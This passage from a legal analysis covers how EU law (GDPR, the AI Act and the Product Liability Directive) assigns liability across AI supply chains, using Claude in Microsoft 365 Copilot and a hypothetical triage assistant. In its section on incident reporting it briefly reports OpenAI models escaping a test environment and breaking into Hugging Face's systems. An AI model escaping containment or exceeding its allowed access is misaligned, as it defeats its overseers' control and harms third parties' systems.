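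A reseller can add another company to the chain. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that customers of Microsoft's cloud can use K3 through Fireworks. Microsoft's terms in *FW-Kimi-K3* call this offering a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warn that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems.

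## Claude inside Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft treats Kimi K3 as another company's product, but it accepts much more responsibility for Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in office software such as Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Anthropic trains Claude, Microsoft builds it into Copilot, and a European employer buys Copilot for its staff. Berry (2026) reports in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* that requests to Claude leave Microsoft's Azure cloud for Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centres, mostly in the United States. Anthropic therefore both develops and hosts Claude.

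Under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, the employer is the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use its employees' personal data. Microsoft is a processor because it handles that data on the employer's behalf. Anthropic's position changed in January 2026.

### From Anthropic's terms to Microsoft's

When Microsoft first offered Claude in Copilot in September 2025, a customer's administrator had to turn it on and accept Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing agreement. Microsoft calls a supplier on such terms an independent processor, and Microsoft's contract terms and safeguards do not cover what that supplier does with the data.

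On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a sub-processor for Microsoft, meaning that it handles personal data Microsoft is handling for its own customers. Microsoft says that its standard Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum now apply to Claude in Copilot, and that Anthropic works under its oversight. Microsoft requires each sub-processor to pass a security and privacy assessment before it starts, monitors it afterwards, and forbids it to use customers' data for anything except the service Microsoft hired it to provide. An employer can now take a complaint about Anthropic's handling of its data to Microsoft, whereas in December 2025 it had to go to Anthropic.

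An arrangement similar to the old one still applies to Anthropic's most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic requires the same 30-day data retention for these models in Copilot as on Amazon Bedrock, according to a statement quoted in Topedia Blog's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview*. Microsoft warns that Anthropic's terms apply to the models and that Anthropic, not Microsoft, controls how the data is stored. The models are off by default in every region. *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Microsoft temporarily barred its own staff from using Fable 5 because of the retention requirement.

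### Where the data goes and who turns Claude on

Microsoft promises European customers by contract to store and process their data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), a commitment it calls the EU Data Boundary. The GDPR doesn't require this, since it lets companies send personal data to the United States under certain conditions. Claude was outside the boundary when Anthropic became a sub-processor, so an employer could have Microsoft's full contract terms and still have its data processed in the United States.

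A supplier can be a sub-processor and still be inside the EU Data Boundary. In July 2026 Microsoft added, under a similar arrangement, models that run on OpenAI's own servers, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that they were inside the boundary. On 5 November the Microsoft executive Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Claude would move inside it by the end of the year for customers in the EU and EFTA. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) gives early December as the start date. Lamanna does not say whose data centres will run Claude inside the boundary.

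British customers are outside the boundary and will stay there. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that Anthropic processes their data in the United States. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* notes that Microsoft has announced no commitment to process it in the UK.

The default settings have changed several times:

| From | EU and EFTA | UK | Most other commercial customers |
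|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Off | Off | Off |
| 7 January 2026 | Off | Off | On |
| 25 March 2026 (Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow) | On for new customers | On for new customers | Main setting already on |
| 9 December 2026 | On unless the customer has chosen otherwise | On unless the customer has chosen otherwise | On |

The March row concerns a separate setting that allowed Claude only inside the Office apps. Microsoft turned it on for European and British organisations that joined after 25 March, and told older customers to check their notices. So for several months, a new customer in France could have Claude off in the main setting but on in Excel, with the processing outside the boundary.

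Microsoft will retire the Office setting on 9 December and move customers who used it to "All users", which allows Claude throughout Copilot for everyone. It will also move customers who never made a choice, but not those who explicitly chose "No users". Lamanna's announcement described Claude as off by default in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) gave administrators until 9 December to opt out. Microsoft has promised to move processing into the boundary by the end of the year, so if the move is gradual, some customers may get Claude before their processing moves.

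The GDPR allows a processor with general authorisation to add sub-processors if it tells the controller beforehand and gives it a chance to object. Microsoft notifies administrators in the European Economic Area and the UK when it changes its list of sub-processors, so an employer that ignores the notices may have accepted Anthropic without anyone there deciding to. An employer that objects loses Copilot Cowork and AI in SharePoint, which Berry points out run only on Claude.

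### One leaked document

Suppose an HR manager at a Danish engineering firm asks Copilot, running an ordinary Claude model, to summarise a letter from an employee's doctor. A fault in Anthropic's serving software puts part of the summary into an answer to another customer. Someone there recognises the employee's name and tells her colleagues about her illness. A court values the harm to her at €10,000.

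**What the employee can claim.** Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone harmed by a breach of the regulation a right to compensation, including for non-financial harm. The employer, as controller, is liable for damage from any unlawful processing it is involved in. Its suppliers, as processors, are liable only if they broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. Keeping data secure is one of those duties, so the employee would probably have a good claim against Anthropic.

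Any of the three companies can avoid liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Microsoft might manage this if it had checked Anthropic properly and its own software had worked. The employer would find it harder, because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says that controllers must check whether sub-processors offer sufficient guarantees, however low the risk. Riskier processing calls for more thorough checks, according to the summary of the Board's opinion on dataprotection.ro, the Romanian regulator's site. A firm that sent medical letters through Claude because of a default setting, and had never checked Anthropic, would have trouble proving that it was not responsible.

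If the employer and Anthropic are both responsible, their liability is joint and several, so the employee can recover the entire €10,000 from her employer in Denmark without suing an American company or proving each party's share of the fault.

Once the employer has paid the compensation, it can use Article 82 to recover the others' shares, based on how responsible each was. If the court finds the employer 10% responsible because of its poor checks and Anthropic 90% responsible, the employer can reclaim €9,000 of the €10,000 from Anthropic. It can't recover anything from Microsoft under Article 82, because Microsoft was not at fault.

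Under Article 28(4), when a sub-processor fails to meet its data protection obligations, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller for them. The employer can therefore also claim the €9,000 from Microsoft, the company it has a contract with, even though Microsoft did nothing wrong. It cannot collect the money twice, and a liability cap in the contract may reduce what it gets. The employee cannot use this rule, because it protects only the controller.

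**What Microsoft can claim.** Microsoft would then have to recover the money from Anthropic under their contract, and would bear the loss if it couldn't. If the fault had been in Amazon's or Google's data centre, Anthropic would normally be liable to Microsoft for it in the same way. If the employee had successfully sued Microsoft for the full amount, Microsoft could also reclaim the employer's 10% share.

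If the manager had used Fable 5 instead, the employee would have the same rights. But the employer could presumably claim only against Anthropic, because Anthropic would be working directly for the employer and not as Microsoft's sub-processor.

The source of the leak matters as much as the contracts. Suppose the letter had been in a shared folder that the whole firm could open, and Copilot had quoted it to a colleague who asked about staff absences. Copilot would have done what the employer's own permissions allowed, so the employer would probably have to pay the €10,000 and be unable to recover it from anyone.

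The hospital patient in the triage example would get much less from these rules, because he would have to show that a breach of the GDPR caused his kidney damage. His lawyer could argue that GDPR security covers lost data as well as leaks, but the Virginia host lost an instruction to page a doctor, and the patient's details remained in the hospital's files. The hospital might have a simpler complaint if the Dutch integrator had promised to keep patients' data in Europe, since sending the request to Virginia would break that promise whether or not anyone came to harm.

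### Who has the records

The employer has to explain the leak before it can argue about money. The GDPR (EUR-Lex) requires it to document the facts of a breach, the effects and what it did in response, in enough detail for the regulator to check. If the risk to the employee is high, the employer must also tell her without undue delay, and in plain language, what kind of breach it was. It must review its risk assessment when the risks change. But if the facts of this breach were recorded at all, they are in Anthropic's logs.

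Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), regard this as a general weakness of EU law, which has become better at naming the organisation with the legal duty than at ensuring it has the evidence. They point out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents or settings behind a particular answer.

Copilot's Researcher feature can write a report with one company's model and improve it with another's, and Berry finds that it is not always clear which model a feature uses. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) treated it as an open question how many of the controls in Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools, could apply to processing by another company. The article dealt with the first arrangement, and Microsoft may have closed some of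 the gap in coverage since.

In the Danish case, the best evidence is the answer the other customer received, but the employer has no right to read that customer's conversations. Even complete records of the employer's own use of Copilot would show only that the manager submitted the letter and received a normal summary. The employer could not tell from them whether the letter leaked at Anthropic or a colleague saw it on a desk.

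The GDPR tries to deal with this through contracts. Microsoft's contract with the employer must oblige it to help with breaches, to supply the information needed to show that it meets its duties, and to allow audits. Microsoft must then impose the same data protection duties on Anthropic. The employer can put its questions to Microsoft, and Microsoft can put them to Anthropic. (The EU AI Act separately requires some suppliers to pass on technical information.)

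These terms are more useful for general assurance than for investigating a single answer. An audit report may show that Anthropic has sound security procedures without showing what its servers did on a particular afternoon. A right to information does not help if the supplier has deleted the log. The Claude models in Copilot with the 30-day retention rule probably leave the best evidence at Anthropic, but Microsoft does not take responsibility for those models.

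Article 82 partly makes up for missing records by putting the burden of proof on the companies. Once the employee has shown that unlawful processing harmed her, the employer has to prove that it was not responsible, which it may be unable to do without Anthropic's logs. The employer may then have to pay for a fault it did not commit, and would need the same logs to show Microsoft that Anthropic failed. There is a reasonable case for making Microsoft bear the loss, since it chose Anthropic and, unlike the employer, has a contract that lets it demand the logs.

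An employer with enough bargaining power could ask for a contract that lists the records Anthropic must keep for each request (model version, time, place of processing and settings), how long it must keep them, and the deadline for handing them over after an incident. It could also ask for an independent auditor to examine records that contain other customers' data. As with cloud hosting, most customers will get the standard contract. An employer that cannot accept those terms for medical letters can restrict Claude to staff who do not handle them.

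## The EU AI Act's division of duties

The EU AI Act gives the triage patient no right to compensation like the one the GDPR gave the Danish employee whose medical letter leaked. Companies owe their duties under the Act to regulators, who can fine them or take a product off the market, and the patient receives no share of the fines. He can complain to a regulator and ask the hospital to explain what part the assistant played in its decision about him. For compensation he would have to use other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive.

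The European Parliament and Council amended the 2024 Act with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Roles in the triage chain

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. The assistant is therefore high-risk, although the same model in a recipe app would not be.

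| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch integrator | Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Manage risks, test accuracy, build in logging and human oversight, pass a conformity assessment before sale, correct faults, report serious incidents |
| Belgian hospital | Deployer (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, pass on problems and incidents |
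| US developer | Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document the model, inform the firms that build on it, follow EU copyright law, publish a summary of the training data |
| US developer, if the model poses systemic risk | The same, with extra duties (Article 55) | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents |
| Frankfurt and Virginia hosts | None of their own | Agree in writing with the integrator what help they will give (Article 25(4)) |

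The Dutch integrator is the provider because it sells the assistant under its own name. Although it neither trained the model nor runs it, it must show before the sale that the whole system meets the Act's requirements. One of these is robustness, which means that the system must cope with errors and faults inside it and in its surroundings. An assistant that can lose an alert without any error message would probably fail that requirement, wherever the fault lies. The integrator therefore has to answer to the regulator even for the parser in Virginia, which it cannot inspect.

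The hospital has a separate duty to use the assistant properly. If the integrator's instructions told nurses to recheck patients who had no alert, and the hospital gave them no time to do so, the hospital would have broken Article 26, but this would not excuse the integrator.

The Act also covers the American developer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, the developer must give integrators the information they need to use the model, including the format of its inputs and outputs. This seems to include the new markers around a tool call. But the duty is to firms that build AI systems, and the Virginia host does not build one. The company that runs the parser may have to rely on the developer's release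 notes or its own contract.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the largest developers' newest models generally qualify.

Neither host has a role of its own under the Act, because neither sells the assistant, as its provider does, or uses it, as its deployer does. The Act also has a role for distributors, which pass on other companies' AI systems, but it treats a model without an interface or other components as only part of a system. The same cloud company may well have a role for another product, as Microsoft does for Copilot.

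Supervision is divided the same way. A Belgian market surveillance authority, the national regulator for product rules, would oversee the assistant, and the European Commission's AI Office would oversee the model. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems built by the same company or corporate group as their model, so it could examine both Claude and Claude Code. The triage chain has two regulators because its model and product have different owners, and neither regulator supervises the hosts as such.

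### When another company becomes the provider

These roles can change after the sale. Under Article 25, which the Commission publishes in its current form as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or any other third party takes over the provider's duties if it does one of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The Belgian hospital would do this if it offered the assistant to nearby clinics under its own brand, though a contract could leave the compliance work with the integrator.
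- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. The hospital's IT department might rewrite the system prompt so that the assistant also decided who could go home.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Deployers could easily become providers without noticing, because putting an existing system to a high-risk use may require no technical work. A hospital ward that started using Copilot to rank emergency patients might become the provider of a high-risk system. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) considers this the likely result when a customer puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use.

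An integrator might try to use the rule on modifications against a host. If the host secretly lowered a model's numerical precision and the assistant became less accurate, the host would arguably be a third party that had substantially modified a high-risk system. The argument is weaker in the triage case, because the Virginia host changed nothing and kept an old parser after the model had changed.

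The first provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to help its successor. It must cooperate closely and supply the information, technical access and other help that the successor needs to comply. The 2026 amendment spells out what this includes:

- technical documentation good enough to assess compliance;
- known limitations and ways in which the system fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing.

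A first provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 text released such a company from handing over documentation, and the amendment made the opt-out more explicit by also releasing it from cooperating. If Microsoft had put such a clause in its terms for Copilot, the hospital in the last example would have all the provider's duties and no right to Microsoft's help under this rule. Suppliers of general-purpose products have a strong reason to use the opt-out because it takes only one sentence.

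Article 25 deals with AI systems, but a firm can also become the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying somebody else's. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's general abilities or its systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission checks whether the firm used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the firm cannot know or estimate that figure, the test uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for one without.

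Suppose the Dutch integrator fine-tunes the triage model, meaning that it continues the training on its own data, here 300 million tokens of medical text. The model has 100 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the integrator would need some 18,500 times more training compute to become the model's provider. Ordinary fine-tuning of a large model will fall far short of this threshold. Even a firm that reached it would have to document only its own changes.

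The compute test can miss changes that matter to users, such as the heavy compression that made CompactifAI's version of gpt-oss-120b much worse at mathematics. Compressing a model normally takes far less than a third of its training compute, so a host could make a model much worse and still count as only a supplier. The Commission calls the test indicative, so it could decide otherwise.

### The written agreement with suppliers

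Article 25(4) is the main provision that applies to a host. The provider of a high-risk system and each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The word "model" was not in the 2024 text, so a developer might have argued that its model was none of the listed items.

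Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from such agreements, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The developers of vLLM therefore owe the Dutch integrator nothing under that provision, even if a fault in vLLM caused the dropped alert. If the integrator had chosen Kimi K2, it would on a literal reading need an agreement with Moonshot, even though Moonshot's licence lets anyone use the model without contacting the company.

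For the triage assistant, the most useful terms would cover the host's software versions and its parser setting. Schnurr recommends that agreements provide for both information that a supplier sends unprompted and information that it gives on request. Under such terms, the Virginia host would warn the integrator before changing its serving software and answer questions after a failure. He also wants limits on the questions, because a large host could otherwise receive too many. A request should relate to a specific duty under the Act, and the integrator should be able to ask more about components that have a greater effect on the system's risks. The host would therefore have to disclose a good deal, because its software determines whether a doctor gets paged.

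Some records, such as logs that contain other customers' data, are too sensitive to hand over. Schnurr suggests that the supplier could show these to a regulator or an independent third party instead. He notes that Article 25(4) does not itself provide a legal basis for this, since it requires the supplier to help the system's provider. The parties could agree by contract to use a third party, but sending the records to a regulator would need official guidance.

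The amendment also lets regulators fine companies that break the rules on helping a new provider or on written agreements. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small and mid-sized companies). But the new clause covers "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company that only provides hosting is not on that list. If the Virginia host refused to sign, it appears that a regulator could fine the Dutch integrator for the missing agreement but not the host. The integrator's practical remedy would be to stop sending requests to Virginia.

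### Separate agreements or a chain

The text of Article 25(4) suggests that the integrator must sign an agreement with every supplier, including those it does not buy from directly. Schnurr argues instead for passing information along the supply chain. The integrator would have agreements only with its direct suppliers, and each of those would get the information it needed from its own suppliers.

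Schnurr's main reason is the accountability horizon, since an integrator cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it does not know exists. An AI agent may also pick a web service while it is running, which leaves no time to negotiate. Separate agreements would also require more contracts. If 200 integrators reached the developer's model through the two hosts, the developer would need 200 contracts, compared with two under a chain of agreements. Schnurr also finds some support in the Act's preamble, which refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". This wording could limit the duty to suppliers that the provider deals with directly.

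He would go further and apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but this would not protect a supplier that had marketed its product for such uses, or that knew of the use and accepted it.

Information passed along a chain of companies is lost if one of them stays silent. If each company passed on nine out of ten notices about changes to the developer's tool-call format, a notice sent from the developer through a host and a reseller to the integrator would arrive 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 90% if the developer told the integrator directly. After an injury, the companies would also have a reason to withhold information. A customer that uses Kimi K3 through Fireworks on Microsoft's cloud may have to put its questions to Microsoft. If Microsoft did not pass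 them on, Schnurr's rule would not entitle the customer to an answer from Fireworks or Moonshot.

Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not specify what suppliers further up the chain owe one another, and he expects that voluntary cooperation may break down once a serious incident occurs. He suggests that official guidance could provide a fallback but does not design one. One possibility would be to let the integrator question the next supplier directly if a company does not respond within a few days. This would keep the number of contracts small, though the next supplier would have to agree to it in advance.

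CERRE's members include companies that these rules affect. Schnurr's paper appeared in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, although the paper states that the views are his own. Limiting the duty to direct contracts would spare large suppliers a lot of work. But the difficulty he describes is real, as the Kimi K2 example shows. A rule that requires impossible contracts would not help the patient.

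### Reporting the patient's injury

A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms listed in the Act, such as death or serious damage to someone's health. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains the reporting rules for high-risk systems that the EU adopted in 2024. The preamble to the 2026 amendment mentions no change to them. Model providers report serious incidents under Article 55.

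| What happened | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Provider of the high-risk system | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | 15 days |
| Death | Provider of the high-risk system | The same authority | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Provider of the high-risk system | The same authority | 2 days |
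| Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Provider of the model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

The deadlines in days are upper limits, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. American telecom companies must notify their regulator of large outages within hours.

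In the triage case, the hospital must immediately inform the Dutch integrator and then the Belgian authority. The integrator must report to the same authority. Suppose the hospital realises on a Monday that a missing alert delayed the treatment but tells the integrator only on Friday. Article 73 counts the 15 days for reporting from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If they run from the hospital's awareness, the integrator has 11 days left. The words about the deployer may apply only when the hospital itself has to report because it cannot reach the integrator, but the integrator would be wise to count from Monday.

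The integrator can report the incident before it knows which component failed. It only has to link the assistant to the injury, which it can do from its own records. It can report when it sent the patient's details to Virginia, that the answer contained no call to the doctor, and that the same request produces a call in Frankfurt. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so the integrator can add that it has asked the Virginia host for the raw output and launch command, and send the rest later.

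The integrator must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authority before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Article 73 does not bind the Virginia host, which could correct its parser the next morning and overwrite the old configuration. Schnurr points out that the Article imposes no duty on suppliers to cooperate in an investigation, so the integrator can rely only on its Article 25(4) agreement. A Belgian regulator may also have little practical power over a company in Virginia.

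The log rules leave a similar gap. A provider must keep the logs that its system generates automatically, but only those under its control. As Schnurr observes, this usually excludes logs on the other side of an API, such as a record of what the Virginia parser discarded. Again, only a contract could require the host to keep that record.

The assistant is probably also a medical device, because EU law generally treats software that informs treatment decisions as one. For medical devices, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The integrator would instead report the kidney damage under the Medical Devices Regulation, within 15 days, or 10 if the decline in the patient's health was unexpected. It would have the same trouble getting evidence from Virginia.

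The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on draft guidance for Article 73 until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December. The draft includes indirect causes, such as an AI system whose faulty medical analysis leads to harm through a doctor's decision, which is close to the triage case. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft treats downtime and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. Claude's degraded answers in 2025 might therefore have counted as a malfunction, but a provider would have had to report it only if it led to one of the listed harms.

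Article 55 requires the developer to track, document and report serious incidents. In the triage case, the developer may never hear of the injury, because Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the developer. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has a separate report form for models covered by Article 55 and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Under the voluntary code of practice that many large developers have signed, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

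In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, and argues that it was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test.

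### When the duties begin

The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It soon used that power to demand information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. An open letter that Uuk describes argues that the EU also needs the means to verify the answers, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

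The high-risk rules come later, because the amendment postponed them:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as triage and hiring |
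| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices |

Article 25 takes effect on the two dates set for high-risk systems, so in December 2026 the Dutch integrator cannot yet use it to demand an agreement from a host. Article 73 began to apply in August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply yet, so in practice providers have nothing to report under it.

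The triage assistant may fall under both high-risk dates, as an Annex III use and as a medical device. The amendment specifies which conformity procedure such a system follows, but its timetable does not make clear which date applies. The integrator would be safer preparing for the earlier date.

If the integrator lawfully sells even one copy before the rules start, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it changes the design significantly. The integrator might regard a switch to a newer version of the model as a routine update, while a regulator might regard it as a significant change. The difference would matter here because the Virginia parser failed when the model's version changed. If the integrator designed the assistant for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it hasn't changed the design significantly.

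## The EU Product Liability Directive: who compensates the injured person

The triage patient cannot get compensation under the AI Act, but may be able to under the EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The Directive entitles a person injured by a defective product to compensation from its manufacturer. The injured person must prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

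Lawyers disagreed over whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. The new directive, which replaces it, lists software in its definition of a product, and its preamble extends this to software that customers use through the cloud. It also treats the provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act, as a manufacturer.

### When the new rules start

The Directive covers products that a company first supplies in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. The original text covered products supplied "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products supplied before that date, so neither covered products first supplied on the day itself. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

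Directives work through national laws, which all 27 member states have to pass by 9 December. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve others had drafts, including Belgium and the Netherlands, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

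If Belgium misses the deadline, the patient cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company. A Belgian court would have to interpret existing Belgian law in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows, and the patient might have a claim against the Belgian state for the delay. In this example, Belgium has passed its implementing law and the Dutch integrator began selling the assistant in January 2027.

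If the integrator had launched the assistant a year earlier, the 1985 directive would normally apply. But the EU treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the only change is a software update. Switching an older assistant to a new version of its model could therefore bring it under the new rules.

### Whether the assistant was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, a court takes into account its failure to do so. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and an assistant that is supposed to page a doctor is similar. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe, so the integrator's instruction that nurses recheck patients even without an alert would not be enough by itself.

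The integrator's own design also looks defective, because its software did not check for missing calls. According to the preamble, a product that needs an internet connection may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. By the same reasoning, an assistant that depends on a server in Virginia should alert the nurse when part of an answer is missing.

A defect would be harder to prove if the model had missed the case. In the earlier comparison of hosts, the model produced no alert for 5 of 100 urgent patients even on a healthy host. The integrator could argue that nobody expects a triage tool to catch everyone. That argument fails for a host that drops every alert, but for a model that misses some patients, the court would have to decide how many misses the public should accept.

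### Which companies are liable

The Dutch integrator is the manufacturer because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. It is also liable for defects in components that it built in or allowed others to connect, so it cannot tell the patient to claim from the provider in Virginia instead. It also cannot reduce what it owes him by showing that the hospital was careless too.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. This defence does not work if the defect comes from software or a connected service that the manufacturer still controls. The integrator therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that the assistant worked on the day of the sale. This is important for hosted models because every fault in Claude's answers in 2025 came from a change that Anthropic made to a service already in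 use.

**The developer.** A company that makes a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component made the whole product defective. The developer might argue that a model's parameters are only information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. That argument seems weak because the model does something when it runs and components can be intangible.

The developer has a better defence on the facts, because its model produced the alert and so the component worked. A court might still find the model defective if the developer had changed the markers around its tool calls without telling the hosts, because courts judge a product's safety partly by its instructions and by the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, such as a parser. The developer could then try to prove that the defect was due to the design of the integrator's product.

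**The host.** The Directive covers a "related service", though not services in general. A related service is a digital service connected to a product in such a way that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Hosting may qualify, because the assistant cannot assess anyone unless a host runs the model. The Virginia host could reply that the assistant would work without it because Frankfurt offers the same service, but Frankfurt had no spare capacity that night.

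The service must also be within the manufacturer's control, which means that the manufacturer makes the connection itself, or authorises or consents to it. Recommending a service, or making a connection technically possible, does not count as consent. The integrator easily meets this test because its own software sent the request to Virginia.

If the Virginia host had instead passed the request to another company without the integrator's permission, the integrator could deny that it controlled that company's service. The patient would have trouble suing the other company under the Directive, because a service outside the manufacturer's control is not a component. He could still base a claim against the integrator on its failure to check for missing calls.

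The host's liability also depends on what it sells. The directive gives traffic data for a navigation system as an example of a related service, and excludes internet access from that category. A company that runs the model and parses its answers resembles the supplier of traffic data, while one that only rents out servers, on which the integrator runs its own parser, is closer to an internet provider.

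The Directive's wording also leaves a gap. Its list of economic operators mentions a "provider of a related service" separately from the manufacturer of a component, but the article on who is liable mentions only the manufacturer. A host could therefore argue that it is not liable because it manufactures nothing. A court would probably reject this argument, because the definition of a component includes related services and the preamble describes extending no-fault liability to them as necessary. The patient could also argue that the parser is itself software and that the host supplied it. No court has yet ruled on these arguments.

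The hospital is not a manufacturer, since it only uses the assistant. The patient may have a claim against the hospital under Belgian medical negligence rules, which the Directive leaves in place, but he would normally have to prove fault.

### Suppliers outside the EU

The developer and the Virginia host are American. When a manufacturer of a product or component is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim from others inside it:

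- the importer, meaning the company that first supplies the foreign product or component in the EU;
- the manufacturer's authorised representative, which acts for it in the EU under a written mandate;
- if there is neither, a fulfilment service provider, which handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch.

The developer probably has an EU representative, because the AI Act requires most model providers from outside the EU to appoint one. If the patient can show that the model was defective, he may be able to sue that representative in Europe. The representative may be a small office or a law firm, which would then need the developer to reimburse it.

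It is harder to find someone in the EU who is liable in place of the Virginia host. The host has no role of its own under the AI Act and may have no representative. Nobody warehouses or dispatches a cloud service, and it is unclear whether anyone "imports" an answer that a server in Virginia sends to a Dutch company. This matters little to the patient as long as the integrator, a company in a neighbouring country, is solvent, because he can recover everything from it.

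A distributor, which resells the product, is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request. This rule gives the patient some help with the accountability horizon. He has three years to sue from when he knew or should have known of the injury, the defect and the identity of the company he could sue. If he could not reasonably have discovered the Virginia host, the three years for suing it have not started. His rights normally end ten years after the product's launch, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

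### Modified products and free software

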